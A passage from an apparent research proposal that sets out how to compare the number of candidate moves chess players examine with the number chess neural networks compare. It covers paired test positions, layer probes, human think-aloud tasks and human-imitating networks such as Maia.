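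The hardest problem, which Cruz left unsolved, is distinguishing a calculated consequence from a pattern already on the board. Pairs of very similar positions could help. Suppose the follow-up move is aimed at an undefended rook in both positions, but in one the opponent's reply also blocks the capture. A network that responds only to the undefended rook should score the first move the same in both positions, while one that calculates the line should score it lower where the capture fails. Researchers would need many such pairs, because the network could have learned a pattern for any single kind of block.

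### A test on the same positions

The human and network figures come from different kinds of positions. Players analyzed middlegame positions with many plausible moves, while the network experiments used puzzles with one or two clear lines. A fair comparison would count the candidate moves that people and networks consider in the same positions.

De Groot's position A is an obvious place to start because two large sets of protocols already exist for it. White's winning move is a bishop capture on d5, which 15 of the 48 Swiss players chose. Only three chose the second-best move, a knight capture on c6 that gives White a solid advantage. Researchers could read the network's move probabilities at each layer to see whether they include the moves that players examined.

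The position is less suitable for experiments that alter the network. Players also considered taking on d5 with a knight, which is the same square as the winning capture, so overwriting the row for d5 would damage both candidates. Proving the win can take lines of up to nine plies, and Cruz found only faint effects at seven. The network might choose the right move without calculating close to the end of the proof.

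The main test would therefore need three new sets of positions, with one, two or three good moves. A strong engine could select them. In the second set, for example, the two best moves might be within a fifth of a pawn of each other, and every other move at least a pawn worse. Researchers shouldn't select positions by the network's own probabilities, as Cruz did, because that settles in advance how many moves the network favours. But they could borrow his rules that the candidates and their follow-ups all land on different squares and that no line ends in checkmate, since the network seems to handle checkmates differently.

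Positions with three suitable lines will be hard to find, since even two were rare in the puzzles that Cruz searched. Ordinary games would be a better source, because puzzle collections favour positions with one solution. Researchers might also have to construct some positions by hand.

Each player would do two tasks on different positions from each set. In the short task, players would see a position for five seconds and then name the moves that had occurred to them. In the long task, they would think aloud for up to 15 minutes. This would give separate figures for the first seconds and for a whole deliberation. Testing the same people throughout matters because individuals differ so much. With the spread that Gobet found, researchers who gave each set to a different group would need about 120 players per group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of one move.

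For the network, researchers would make three counts in each position:

- The effective number of candidates at each layer.
- The number of candidates whose follow-up a probe can read from the network. The probe that Jenner and colleagues used reads the row for the square where the first move lands, so researchers could apply a similar one to each candidate in turn. They would have to train it on alternative moves too, and compare it with a probe on an untrained network.
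- The number of candidates whose raw score changes in the right direction when researchers alter information about the follow-up.

The last count is the one to compare with the number of moves players examine, because it includes only moves whose consequences the network used.

A network that imitates people would be worth including. *Chessformer* (2026) introduces Maia-3, which predicts the moves that human players choose and gets 57.1 per cent right. Its effective number should be high wherever players disagree, even if each of them considers only one move, so it would show how misleading the first count can be. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* studies a Maia network at different skill levels while its weights stay fixed. Researchers could use such a network to see whether the other two counts change with skill, as some of the human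 figures do.

If a network only recognises good moves, its effective number might still rise from about one to about three across the three sets, because it has learned that several moves are good. The last count should stay near zero. If the network compares lines, the last count should reach at least two in the sets with two or three good moves. It might also reach two in the first set, because a searcher may have to examine a move to find out that it is inferior.

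A last count of three or four, close to the players' totals, would be the first direct support for using the human numbers. A count of 15 would suggest that the network compares far more moves than people do, and that the human numbers are a poor guide. A count of one or zero would be harder to interpret, because the network might not be comparing moves, or it might spread information about each line over many squares and layers, where changing one square at a time would miss it.
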